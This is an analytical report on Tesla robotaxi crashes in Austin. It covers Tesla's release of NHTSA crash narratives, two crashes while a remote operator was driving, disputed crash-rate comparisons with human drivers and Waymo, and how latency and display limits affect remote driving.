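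The Austin school district has documented 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars for a software fix that it said it had finished installing in November, before the January incident. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars on 9 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported it complete.

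## May 2026: Tesla discloses two crashes under remote driving

In mid-May 2026, NHTSA's public crash data for the first time included a readable narrative for every robotaxi crash Tesla had reported, 17 in all, from July 2025 to March 2026. On 15 May, O'Kane reported in TechCrunch that a remote employee had been driving in at least two of them. Electrek reviewed all 17 and wrote that Tesla had "quietly" lifted its redactions. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) credited an X user with sharing the news, so Tesla probably made no announcement.

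O'Kane had good reason to write "at least two", because readers can tell that a remote operator was driving only if Tesla says so. Alvarez labelled two of the 17 crashes as remote operation, and Tesla mentioned no remote operator in the other 15 narratives. If Tesla left a remote takeover out of one of those 15, readers would blame the software for that crash.

### How Tesla released the narratives

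Tesla updated its old reports, which kept their numbers but got new versions. *Report 13781-14043*, the Platform Aeronaut website's copy of the NHTSA record for the January 2026 crash, is version 2. In a short preface, Tesla says that the update does not materially change the facts and "only removes confidential or personally identifying information" so that the public can read the narrative. The same preface appears in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-11507*, about a July 2025 crash in which an SUV hit a stationary robotaxi from behind.

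The preface is ambiguous. Electrek took the update to mean that Tesla had dropped its confidentiality claim, which would leave the text unchanged. Taken literally, though, the preface means that Tesla removed something before refiling. If it did, readers cannot tell where. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the agency's guide to the fields in its crash files, says that redactions normally leave a visible mark in the public text, and the January narrative has none. NHTSA should still have the originals.

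The narratives are therefore Tesla's account of the crashes, possibly edited, and NHTSA publishes such accounts without checking them. They are still credible on the main point, because Tesla had no obvious reason to falsely report that an employee drove a car into a fence.

Tesla probably refiled about a month before anyone noticed. According to the log in NHTSA's guide, each monthly release covers reports received up to about a month earlier. The release of 15 May 2025, for example, covered reports received by 15 April. If the agency kept to that schedule in 2026, it had Tesla's updates by mid-April, roughly three weeks after the court ruling and the letter to Markey. In that case, when Consumer Reports (2026) objected to redacted narratives on 4 May, the agency already had readable versions of Tesla's robotaxi reports but had not yet published them. The submission dates in the files cannot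 confirm this because, according to NHTSA's website, they show when a company first filed a report, not when it last changed it.

Tesla's reason for releasing the narratives is unknown. Electrek reported none in May or in its July article *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), which looked back on the release. The court had not required the release, since it had sided with Tesla on the narratives. Tesla may have concluded that the robotaxi narratives would help it. Electrek, which had criticised the redactions for months, decided after reading the narratives that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's software, and called the secrecy "a self-inflicted wound". Pressure from Markey may also have played a part, although Tesla had declined to answer his question about crashes only weeks earlier.

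Whatever the motive, the release weakens Tesla's earlier case for secrecy. Tesla has now shown that it can describe a robotaxi crash in terms it is willing to publish, and the two accounts of remote driving contain nothing about software versions or data collection.

### Crashes in customers' cars

The release covered only the robotaxis. Tesla continued to withhold the narratives of crashes involving Autopilot and Full Self-Driving in customers' cars, so Markey and Blumenthal were still complaining to NHTSA in June. In September, Lambert's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (2026) still treated fatal crashes as something readers had to search for in Tesla's filings.

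ArenaEV reported that Tesla logged 207 driver-assistance crashes for May 2026 alone, about twelve times the number of robotaxi crashes in the nine months up to March. There is no obvious reason a competitor would learn more from the driver-assistance narratives than from the robotaxi ones. Tesla may have treated the two differently for a legal reason, since a recent court ruling had favored it on the driver-assistance reports.

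### July 2025: across the street and into a fence

Before the first crash under remote driving, a robotaxi was stopped on the right side of a street in Austin with a safety monitor and no passengers on board. The automated driving system did not move the car forward, and the monitor asked for support.

A remote operator took control and, according to Engadget's summary of O'Kane's report, sped up. Alvarez reports that the operator turned left towards the opposite side of the street. The car went up the curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla did not explain what the operator was trying to do. Pulling out around an obstacle and turning the car round would both begin with a left turn from that position.

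A car that turns left from the right-hand side of a street has to cross the rest of the road before it reaches the far curb. At 8 mph, crossing a street 30 feet wide would take about two and a half seconds, and longer from a standing start. Tesla did not give the street's width, and it may have been narrower, but the operator and the monitor probably both had a few seconds to notice that the car was heading for a curb. Tesla also did not say whether there was traffic in the lane that the car crossed.

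Tesla reported a minor injury without hospitalization, one of two injuries in the 17 crashes. NHTSA's injury field covers alleged as well as confirmed injuries, so the entry may reflect only a complaint of pain. Tesla did not identify the injured person, but it was most likely the monitor, because the car carried no passengers and hit a fence. Privacy is unlikely to explain the omission, since Tesla did identify the injured person in the other case, also in July 2025, when a monitor reported pain after an SUV hit the robotaxi from behind.

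Alvarez also notes that Tesla corrected the report on the fence crash to show that no air bag had deployed and the car had not been towed. Presumably an earlier version had these entries wrong. Either an air bag deployment or a tow would have put the crash under the five-day deadline.

### January 2026: into a construction barricade

The second crash happened at 3:44 a.m. in clear weather. Another robotaxi was driving straight along an Austin street, again with a monitor and no passengers. Tesla did not give the purpose of the trip. It may have been a test or a trip to reposition the car, since the service closed at midnight when it launched in 2025.

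The monitor asked for help with navigation. Once the car had stopped, a remote operator took over and drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site, hitting it at about 9 mph. The collision scraped the front-left fender and tire, and Tesla reported no injuries.

In Platform Aeronaut's copy, Tesla coded the car's movement before the crash as "Lane / Road Departure", which in NHTSA's guide means that the vehicle left its original lane. In the narrative, Tesla says the operator drove straight on. Both could be true if the construction site had shifted the lane to one side, because a driver who kept going straight would then leave the lane and might well hit a barricade. This is a guess, but it would explain both entries and the damage at only one corner of the car.

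Tesla also reported that the car was within its operational design domain, meaning the software should have been able to drive at that place and time. This makes it harder to attribute the monitor's call for help to unusual conditions.

The record gives March 2026 as the submission date, which under NHTSA's definition means that Tesla first reported the crash that month, although one of its employees had been in the car and another had been driving it remotely in January. The report number is consistent with a late filing, since Alvarez lists five other reports on January crashes that have lower, consecutive numbers. The press had included those five crashes in its count of 14 by February, but not the barricade crash. Tesla may have been slow to estimate the damage or to decide that the crash was reportable. It reported the crash to NHTSA in the same month that it left Markey's question about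 such crashes unanswered.

Engadget's article could mislead on this point, because it dates Tesla's disclosure to lawmakers to March 2025, a year too early.

### The crashes and Tesla's own rules

The table sets the two narratives beside the rules that Tesla described to Markey.

| Tesla's rule | July 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An operator takes over only at 2 mph or less | Car standing still | Car standing still |
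| Top speed of 10 mph | 8 mph | About 9 mph |
| Remote staff step in only on request | Monitor asked for support | Monitor asked for help with navigation |
| Direct control is the last resort | No earlier attempt mentioned | No earlier attempt mentioned |
| The system checks the connection and the car first | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both operators apparently stayed within Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving, which may have kept the damage small. In January the operator was driving at close to that speed at night, beside a construction site. Operators still have to decide when even 10 mph is too fast.

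It is less clear that remote driving was the last resort. According to Tesla's letter, an operator can also change the car's path or give it a new waypoint while the ADS keeps driving. That seems a natural response to a monitor who wants help with navigation. The January operator may have tried this and failed, perhaps because the software would not accept any path past the site, or may have started driving without trying it. With remote assistance, the software would still have been responsible for avoiding the barricade.

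In both cases Tesla reported that the ADS was engaged. Under NHTSA's 30-second rule, that entry does not show who was driving, but it may indicate how long the operators had been in control. If the ADS switches off when an operator takes over, the entry implies that each car crashed within 30 seconds of the takeover. At 9 mph or less, a car travels at most about 400 feet in that time. Alternatively, Tesla may treat the ADS as engaged throughout a remote drive, perhaps because the operator's commands pass through it. In that case the entry does not indicate how long the drive lasted.

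### What Tesla left out

Readers could have learned that a remote employee was involved without the narratives, because NHTSA's form has a coded field for the type of driver or operator, and a company cannot claim confidentiality for it. The choices in the agency's guide include a person in the vehicle, a remote person, both, and none. For these two crashes, "both" seems to be the right answer, since a monitor was in the car and an operator was driving it remotely.

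Platform Aeronaut's copy of the January record has "None" in this field. NHTSA defines that as nobody being responsible for any of the driving, which is wrong for this crash, but the website may display empty fields that way. Electrek found in July that in every report except the newest one on remote driving, Tesla had either left the field blank or listed an operator in the vehicle. If Tesla had filled it in fully, the public could have seen in 2025 that a remote worker had a role in the fence crash, even with the narrative withheld. The public would not have known what the role was, because NHTSA uses the same code for people who can drive a car and people who can only assist it.

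The largest gap in the now-public narratives is what the operators could see. Tesla did not say whether the fence or the barricade was visible on the operator's screen, how well the video link was working, or whether the operator noticed the danger and braked too late. It also did not say whether the operators were in Austin or in Palo Alto. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether the problem was a careless operator, a poor camera view or delayed video, each of which would need a different remedy.

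The monitors' role is almost as unclear. Tesla wrote that each car had a monitor but did not say where the monitor sat, which controls the monitor could reach, or whether the monitor tried to stop the car. A monitor who has just handed a problem to a remote operator may also assume that the operator can see the fence, and so react a second or two late.

Tesla said equally little about its software. According to Electrek's summary, the ADS "wasn't proceeding forward" in July, but Tesla did not explain why. It also did not say whether the ADS detected the fence or the barricade while the operator was driving, or whether it could have braked if it had. Tesla left the same question open in its letter to Markey, and these crashes would have been obvious cases to use in answering it.

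Tesla had room to include the missing details. Without its preface, the January narrative has four sentences and about 70 words, while NHTSA's guide allows 4,000 characters. The agency's rules permit such a short account. A company has to update a report when it receives new information, but it does not have to look for more. Tesla probably has much of the missing information already, because it told Markey that it logs every remote action, and the cars drive by camera. On NHTSA's form, a company ticks a box to indicate whether video and data transmitted from the car are available, but it does not have to attach the recordings.

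## The other fifteen crashes and the crash rate

As far as Tesla's narratives show, no remote driver was involved in the other 15 crashes. In eight, another road user hit the robotaxi. In six, the robotaxi touched a fixed or parked object while the automated driving system (ADS) was driving, and in one the car struck a dog. With the fence and barricade crashes, in which a remote operator was driving, eight of the 17 crashes involved fixed or parked objects. Two out of eight is a large share if remote driving is as rare as Tesla told Markey.

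### Who hit whom

The table sorts the 15 crashes, using the narratives that Electrek and Alvarez published. The speed is the robotaxi's own.

| Month | Speed | What happened | Passengers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another road user hit the robotaxi** | | | |
| July 2025 | 0 mph | SUV crept into its rear at a red light | No |
| July 2025 | 2 mph | SUV hit its rear in a right-turn lane | No |
| September 2025 | 6 mph | Car reversing the wrong way in a parking lot hit its side | No |
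| September 2025 | 0 mph | Pedicab (a bicycle taxi) clipped its mirror at a red light | No |
| November 2025 | 0 mph | Motor scooter hit its rear at a red light | Yes |
| January 2026 | 0 mph | Turning city bus sideswiped it at a red light | Yes |
| March 2026 | 0 mph | Car hit its rear as it waited to turn left | No |
| March 2026 | 0 mph | Pickup truck hit its rear at a stop sign | Yes |
| **Animal** | | | |
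| September 2025 | 27 mph | Dog ran into its path | No |
| **The ADS touched a fixed or parked object** | | | |
| September 2025 | 6 mph | Metal chain at a parking lot entrance | Yes |
| October 2025 | 18 mph | Trailer hitch sticking out into the street | No |
| December 2025 or January 2026 | 17 mph | Curb, after a puncture | Yes |
| January 2026 | 1 mph | Utility pole, while reversing out of a blocked alley | No |
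| January 2026 | 2 mph | Curb, while reversing into a parking space | No |
| January 2026 | 4 mph | Parked tow truck on a narrow street | Yes |

Alvarez counts eight "third-party" crashes and seven "ADS contact" crashes, which is the same tally except that Alvarez groups the dog crash with the crashes into objects. That grouping seems to blame the software too much, since the car had slowed and steered away before the dog ran into its bumper.

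The coded fields in NHTSA's data mostly agree with the narratives, but some entries are odd. For the crash involving the dog, Tesla coded the car as "Stopped" but gave its speed as 27 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* on the trailer hitch crash says the robotaxi needed a tow, although Tesla describes only a knock to a side mirror. Platform Aeronaut also shows a tow for the car that the reversing driver hit. Tesla corrected tow entries in its reports on the fence and chain crashes, so it may have overlooked these two. Electrek dates the puncture to December, while Alvarez dates it to January. These discrepancies don't change the tally, but using tows to identify the serious crashes would probably give the wrong ones.

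### A hospital visit, a puncture and a trailer hitch

The crash with the worst recorded injury happened in July 2025 in a slip lane, a short lane that lets right-turning traffic bypass the junction. The robotaxi stopped at the yield sign for cross traffic, then crept forward at up to 2 mph while still yielding, and an SUV hit it from behind. The safety monitor later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. This is the report that Tesla revised in December to add a hospital visit, after first reporting only property damage, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxi’ adds 5 more crashes in Austin in a month* (2026).

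In this crash, the SUV ran into the robotaxi. While the narrative was still withheld, readers of the coded fields could easily get this backwards. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) described it as "a right turn crash into an SUV".

The driver behind usually gets the blame for a crash like this, but Electrek asks whether overcautious software makes such crashes more likely. It might, because a driver waiting in a slip lane tends to look left for a gap and may assume the car in front has gone once it starts to roll. One of the March crashes could have a similar explanation. The robotaxi was waiting at a flashing yellow arrow for an oncoming vehicle when the car that had stopped behind it drove into it.

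Another crash, one of five reported that January, was into a fixed object at 17 mph. According to the narrative, uneven pavement punctured the right rear tire, which touched the corner of a curb as the car slowed to pull over. The ADS then began a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, as a Level 4 system should after a failure. This account makes the crash look much milder than Gioino's description of it as perhaps the most damning of the five. A careful human driver might have steered around the bad pavement, but Tesla does not say how visible it was.

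The trailer hitch crash reflects worse on the software, because only the robotaxi was moving. It had turned left onto a residential street, where a dump trailer was parked in a driveway with its gooseneck hitch (the long arm that couples it to a truck) sticking out over the road. The car's side mirror struck the hitch at 18 mph. The damage was apparently small, but a slightly larger misjudgment at that speed could have been expensive or dangerous.

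Electrek concludes from the collisions with the chain, hitch, pole and curbs that the system handles small or unusual obstacles poorly, and suspects that radar and ultrasonic sensors would have helped. That is plausible for some of these crashes, but Tesla doesn't say whether the ADS detected any of the objects. It may have detected the hitch, for example, and misjudged the gap.

### One crash per 57,000 miles

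A crash count means little without the distance driven, which NHTSA does not require companies to report. In February 2026, Electrek estimated a rate of one crash per 57,000 miles. It read about 700,000 paid miles through November off a chart in Tesla's earnings report, extrapolated to 800,000 by mid-January, and divided by the 14 crashes then on record.

Electrek compared this with two figures for human drivers. Tesla's safety report gives the average American one minor collision per 229,000 miles, which would make the robotaxis' crash rate four times as high. NHTSA's data give roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, which would make it more than eight times as high. Gioino soon repeated the estimate in Fortune, as did Grzelewski (2026) in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*. Both relied on Electrek's arithmetic, so they do not corroborate it.

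The mileage estimate is uncertain. Weeks earlier, Electrek itself had put the total through November at about 500,000 miles in *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*, also citing a chart in the fourth-quarter earnings report. If that figure is right and the fleet added 100,000 miles by mid-January, the rate would be one crash per 43,000 miles.

The definition of "paid" miles could shift the estimate the other way. Nine of the 14 crashes happened with no passengers on board. If paid miles are only those driven with a customer in the car, Electrek counted crashes on empty trips but not the miles driven on those trips. The five crashes with passengers would then come to one per 160,000 paid miles. Tesla may define paid miles more broadly, however.

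The count of 14 also left out the January barricade crash, which was not in the data Electrek used. If that crash happened before the middle of January, the count should have been 15 and the rate one crash per 53,000 miles.

Fourteen is a small number, too, and chance could have made it noticeably higher or lower. If crashes occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% Poisson interval (a standard range for the true average behind a count of random events) is about 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. Over 800,000 miles, that is one crash per 34,000 to 104,000 miles. A driver who matched the benchmark of one crash per 229,000 miles would average 3.5 crashes over the same 800,000 miles, and the probability of 14 or more would be less than 1 in 10,000. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap between the robotaxis and the human figures. If the comparison is misleading, the problem must be the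 mileage or what counts as a crash.

### Which crashes the human figures count

Tesla calculated its 229,000-mile figure for minor collisions instead of counting them. It starts from federal estimates of the miles Americans drive and of the vehicles involved in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. That gives its "U.S. average" for major collisions, one per 699,000 miles. Tesla then applies the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars, which works out to about three to one. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) and Gioino both took the result to describe people driving Teslas, but it is meant to describe American drivers in general.

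The benchmark therefore depends on what Tesla's cars register as a minor collision. If an owner is parking and a tire touches a curb at 2 mph, the car may not register it. In a robotaxi, the monitor can report it, and NHTSA's data includes contacts this slight. Platform Aeronaut has a report of this kind of curb contact, filed as a crash with a fixed object.

The 500,000-mile figure is a worse match because it covers only crashes that police recorded. Tesla cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. About 72% of police-reported crashes involve only property damage, so for every 100 crashes in the police data, there are roughly 220 in total. Including the unreported crashes, human drivers crash about once every 226,000 miles, which is close to Tesla's benchmark and to the rough estimate of 200,000 miles given by Electrek and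 EVXL. On that basis, the robotaxis appear to crash about four times as often as human drivers, rather than eight times as often.

Few of Tesla's 14 crashes seem to have involved the police. Platform Aeronaut lists the Austin Police Department as the investigating agency for the bus crash, but lists no agency for the crashes involving the dog, the hitch, the tow truck, the reversing car or the parking curb. If only one or two of the 14 would appear in police data, Tesla's rate would be one crash per 400,000 to 800,000 miles, about the same as the human rate. This estimate is rough because police can record a crash without investigating it, and the agency listings may be incomplete.

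Waymo's record shows how badly raw crash counts can mislead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo with people driving in the same places over the same period. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, or one per 781,000 and one per 246,000 miles. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* instead divided Waymo's 1,267 reported crashes by 125 million driverless miles and got one per 98,600 miles. By Electrek's method, that figure would make Waymo more than twice as dangerous as a human driver.

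Nobody appears to have made such a comparison for Tesla's first 14 crashes, which would have provided little data. Even Waymo's result for Austin, 4% worse than human drivers, rested on a sample that IIHS called relatively small. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Its data on automated vehicles cover only driverless operation, which would exclude Tesla's early crashes because every car had a monitor. It also allows for uncertainty about which crashes, with human or automated drivers, would be reported to the police.

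### How far the narratives excuse the software

The narratives support a fairly favorable reading of the 14 crashes. Other road users caused six of them, a dog ran into the car in another, and a remote operator drove into the fence. In the remaining six, the ADS drove the car into something, a rate of one per 133,000 miles over about 800,000 miles. One of these followed a puncture, and the reversing and parking contacts happened at 1 or 2 mph. Neither injury was serious, as far as the reports show, and neither happened when the ADS drove the car into something.

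However, the robotaxis' rate of one crash per 133,000 miles cannot fairly be compared with the human rate of one per 229,000, because only the robotaxi figure leaves out blameless crashes. Human drivers also get hit at red lights, and Tesla's benchmark includes those collisions. Removing them would also improve the human rate. The narratives help in judging what the software did wrong, but they do not make Electrek's comparison valid.

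The benchmark may also be too easy for a new car to beat. Vehicle safety specialist Philip Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's "US average" describes cars more than 12 years old. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about Tesla's driver-assistance figures and suggests comparing them with figures for manually driven Teslas that have modern safety features. All 17 robotaxis were 2026 Model Ys. A person driving the same car would probably do better than the average American driver, so the robotaxis would look worse in that comparison.

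The monitors are the main reason to doubt a favorable reading of these crashes. One was on board in every crash, and monitors may have prevented others by stopping the car in time. Even a few such interventions would be significant compared with six contacts. ArenaEV notes that Tesla has not published how often monitors intervened, so nobody outside the company can say how the software would have performed alone.

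Waymo is in one respect a better comparison than the human figures, because it reports to NHTSA under the same order as Tesla. Waymo had one crash per 98,600 miles without monitors, while Tesla had one per 57,000 miles with them. Waymo's total also includes crashes from before NHTSA added a damage threshold for minor ones, which if anything makes Waymo look worse. But 98,600 miles is just inside the range that chance allows for Tesla, and the two companies drive in different places, so the comparison is evidence against Tesla but isn't conclusive.

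Electrek's estimate was a reasonable warning while the narratives were secret, but the data can't support its claim that the robotaxis were "four times worse than humans." The data also don't show that the robotaxis were safer than human drivers. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, whom Grzelewski quotes, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That was still true for Tesla after the narratives were released.

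### Estimates for cars without monitors

Later figures avoid the problem of the monitors because they cover cars without them. According to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026), Tesla's AI chief told investors in July 2026 that the company's unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, from Brad Munchen's newsletter Motorhead (2026), counts three driverless crashes a month in NHTSA's data from May to July, so Tesla's use of "notable" must exclude many crashes.

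That makes six crashes by the end of June and nine by the end of July. Dividing Tesla's mileage by these counts gives one crash per 42,000 to 63,000 miles, about the same as Electrek's estimate for the cars with monitors. With so few crashes, the true figure could be from about 22,000 to 173,000 miles per crash. This is the most recent estimate with a traceable mileage source.

Motorhead's own totals are newer and more favourable to Tesla. It counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly two million miles through September, or one per 83,000 miles. But it gives no source for the mileage, which would mean that the fleet drove about 1.6 million miles in the ten weeks after Tesla's announcement, four times as much as in the six months before it. The fleet may have grown that fast, but the crash rate is reliable only if the mileage is correct.

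## Why a remote driver can hit a fixed object at low speed

Remote operators in Austin hit a fence and a construction barricade at about 9 mph, a speed at which a car needs less than two metres to stop once its brakes are on. Latency, the best-known weakness of remote driving, probably adds only a metre or two to the stopping distance at that speed. The crashes may have had more to do with what the operators could see and how soon they understood it.

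### From the camera to the brakes

A remote driver works in a loop. Cameras on the car take pictures, a computer compresses them, and a modem sends them over the mobile network. A second computer unpacks them and shows them on the operator's screen. The operator looks, decides, and turns a wheel or presses a pedal. The network carries the command back to the car, where actuators (the motors and valves that move the steering and brakes) carry it out, and the cameras record the result.

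Every step takes time. A camera that takes 15 pictures a second can miss a change for up to 67 milliseconds (ms) before the later steps add their own delay. Compression adds to the delay and removes detail from the picture.

One-way latency is the delay from the camera to the screen or from the pedal to the brakes. Round-trip latency is the sum of both. Reaction time is the time the operator needs to notice something and move a hand or foot, and a faster network doesn't shorten it. The one-way delays that most companies gave Senator Markey therefore understate the total delay a remote driver would face. Motional's two figures, for example, add up to a round trip of 380 ms.

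Video usually takes longer to transmit than a steering command because it contains far more data. *Design, Implementation, and Empirical Validation of a Framework for Remote Car Driving* describes tests with a Toyota Prius on a commercial 4G network in Britain. Joystick commands reached the car in about 32 ms, but the video took 648 ms on average. Shrinking the picture to a third of its pixels cut the delay by only 85 ms. The researchers concluded that the video delay had to fall below 250 ms. They used an ordinary plug-in modem, so Tesla's link may be much faster.

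Video delay also makes objects ahead look farther away than they are. If the video is 0.3 seconds old, a car driving toward a barricade at 9 mph is 1.2 metres closer to it than it looks on the screen.

### Stopping from 9 mph

Tesla has published no latency figure, so the delay in this example is only illustrative. Suppose the round trip takes 0.3 seconds, the operator needs one second to react, and the car then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop. A speed of 9 mph is 4.0 metres per second. The stopping distance is:

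speed × (latency + reaction time) + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The car travels 1.2 metres during the delay, 4.0 metres while the operator reacts and 1.6 metres while braking, a total of 6.8 metres, or about 22 feet. A driver in the car with the same reaction time would need 5.6 metres to stop.

The table repeats the calculation with other delays. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman, 2025) is the source of the 150 ms figure and treats it as a moderate delay typical of 4G and 5G networks.

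| Assumed delay | Travel during the delay | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None (driver in the car) | 0 m | 5.6 m |
| 150 ms (Musicant and colleagues) | 0.6 m | 6.2 m |
| 300 ms (the example above) | 1.2 m | 6.8 m |
| 380 ms (Motional's round trip) | 1.5 m | 7.1 m |
| 680 ms (the Prius over 4G) | 2.7 m | 8.3 m |

The operator's reaction time accounts for the largest part of the distance in every row. An operator who notices the barricade two seconds late adds eight metres, far more than the slowest link in the table does.

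Latency matters most when the operator leaves no margin. If a remote operator brakes at the last moment that would have worked from the driver's seat, a delay of 0.3 seconds leaves only 0.4 metres for braking, and the car hits the barricade at nearly 8 mph. With the same delay, an operator who had planned to stop two metres short would still have stopped in time.

### Experiments with remote drivers

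The 300 ms threshold that Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited comes from a 2019 simulator study of 28 people, in which Stefan Neumeier and colleagues found that a delay of about that length already made driving worse. Markey's office wrote that such a delay can make remote driving "dangerous", which goes somewhat further than the finding, because worse driving in a simulator doesn't show how much delay makes a real car unsafe.

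Other evidence is mixed. *Cross-layer latency analysis for 5G NR in V2X communications* describes an earlier test over 4G and 5G in which people drove in a straight line and through a slalom. The researchers saw no strong link between network delay and driving performance, and judged remote driving feasible below 40 km/h (25 mph), well above Tesla's cap of 10 mph. Perhaps drivers can adapt to a delay on a course they know by steering early, which is harder on a blocked street.

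Researchers also disagree about how much it matters when latency varies from moment to moment. *Network Latency in Teleoperation of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, says that long and variable latency makes remote driving nearly impossible, but Neumeier and colleagues found that variation did not consistently make their drivers perform worse.

Delay can cause steering errors even at walking pace. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), operators changed lanes on a road banked at five degrees. At 1.2 metres per second (2.7 mph) with a 500 ms delay, and without the software assistance being tested, a wheel ended up an average of 0.15 metres over the lane border. The average comes from only three trials, but an error of that size could cause a scrape in a narrow gap.

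#### Depth and field of view

Ordinary video is flat, so a remote driver has to judge distance from the size and position of things on the screen. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) tested how much the display matters by having 18 people, mostly students, remotely drive a real car-sized vehicle around a parking lot. The course was about 40 metres long and included a parking task, a tight turn, an obstacle and a stop line.

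Each person drove it three times, with a different display each time. One showed video from three cameras. Another showed only points from lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The third combined front video with a lidar view from above. People finished faster with the combined display and found it easier to use than either of the others. The difference in time was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and finishing faster does not necessarily mean driving more safely.

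The result is still useful here because a slow mobile network cannot explain why one display worked better than another. The operators sat in the same parking lot, and the video transmitter added no more than 25 ms, though Kuczma and colleagues did not measure the total delay. Tesla's cars drive using cameras, so its operators presumably have no lidar view, but software can estimate distances from camera images.

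Remote drivers also don't feel the vehicle's motion through the seat. In *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, people who had driven a Level 4 vehicle remotely over 5G said that the steering wheel and pedals felt different and that their view was slightly limited. Their workstation had three screens covering about 180 degrees but did not move with the vehicle.

#### Experience on real streets

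The best evidence from traffic comes from Vay, which runs a car-sharing service with remotely driven cars. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 of its trainees in Las Vegas. Hans works for Vay, which supported his work. A safety driver in each car could override the trainee with the pedals or steering wheel.

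The trainees drove 14,292 km, and the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a trainee's mistake, about once every 78 km (49 miles). This excludes technical failures and mistakes by other road users. Problems were most common in a trainee's first 200 km, when typical mistakes included braking late for traffic signs. In a survey of the company's remote drivers, 57.9% found braking difficult, partly because they could not feel the car and found distance and speed hard to judge.

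These drivers were trainees on streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, so the rate does not apply to Tesla, though the learning curve may. If a typical remote drive at Tesla covers 100 metres, an operator would need 2,000 of them to reach 200 km. Tesla says it rarely uses direct control. If so, its operators get little practice on the job and would have to learn in training instead.

#### Taking over a stopped car

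An operator who connects to a stuck car first has to work out where it is and why it stopped. One expert quoted in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described a sensible order in which the car asks for support, the operator assesses the situation, and the operator then takes over if the car has reached a safe state.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviewed studies of drivers inside cars taking over from automation and found mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when another task had occupied their minds. A remote operator probably needs longer to understand the scene because they have not been on the trip. If the car is stationary, the operator can take that time unless traffic or a queue of requests makes them hurry.

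### Explanations for the two Austin crashes

In July 2025 the operator turned left across a street, drove up the curb and hit a fence at 8 mph. At that speed a car travels about 3.5 feet in 0.3 seconds, so a delay of that length does not explain well why the car crossed a whole street. Frozen video would explain it better. If the video had frozen for two and a half seconds, the car would have travelled about 30 feet before the operator saw anything new. Tesla's account does not mention a connection problem, but it is so short that the omission is weak evidence against one.

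The operator may also have misjudged the clearance. If the operator was trying to turn the car around, the street may have been too narrow to do it in one sweep. This is fairly easy to judge from the driver's seat, but on a flat screen the far curb may look further away than it is. The lack of physical feedback could have made things worse, since a driver in the car would have felt the wheels climb the curb, while a remote driver might have seen only a jolt in the picture. How much that mattered depends on the distance from the curb to the fence, which Tesla did not give. If it was one metre, the car covered it in less than 0.3 seconds, and hardly any driver could have reacted.

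Latency could also have contributed to the increase in speed that Engadget mentions, because an operator who presses the accelerator and sees no response may press harder. Tesla's limit on acceleration should have reduced this problem if it already applied in July 2025.

The January 2026 crash looks more like a problem of view or clearance. It happened at night, and Kuczma and colleagues note that camera images get worse in the dark. Damage to only one corner suggests the car almost cleared the barricade. The operator may have seen the barricade and thought there was room, or missed it at the edge of the picture while watching the road ahead.

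The car hit the barricade at about 9 mph, and Tesla's speed cap is 10 mph. Firm braking takes off 1 mph in less than a tenth of a second. If the cap applied that night, neither the operator, the monitor nor the software had braked hard for longer than that. The operator may never have seen the barricade, or may have expected to miss it. The operator may also have seen it very late, with the brake command reaching the car later still, so the speed does not rule out latency.

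Either crash could have happened because the operator understood the scene too late. Both cars were stopped when the operators took over, but Tesla did not say how long the operators looked before driving. Before the January crash, the monitor had asked for help with navigation, so the operator may have been thinking about the route and paid less attention to objects beside it.

The published reports are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct, but Tesla's own logs probably would be. If the operator sent a brake command before the impact but it reached the car too late, that would suggest latency. If the operator sent none, the recorded video would show whether the barricade was visible. If it was visible and the operator steered steadily as if to pass it, the likely cause is misjudged clearance.

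### Speed caps, stationary starts and automatic braking

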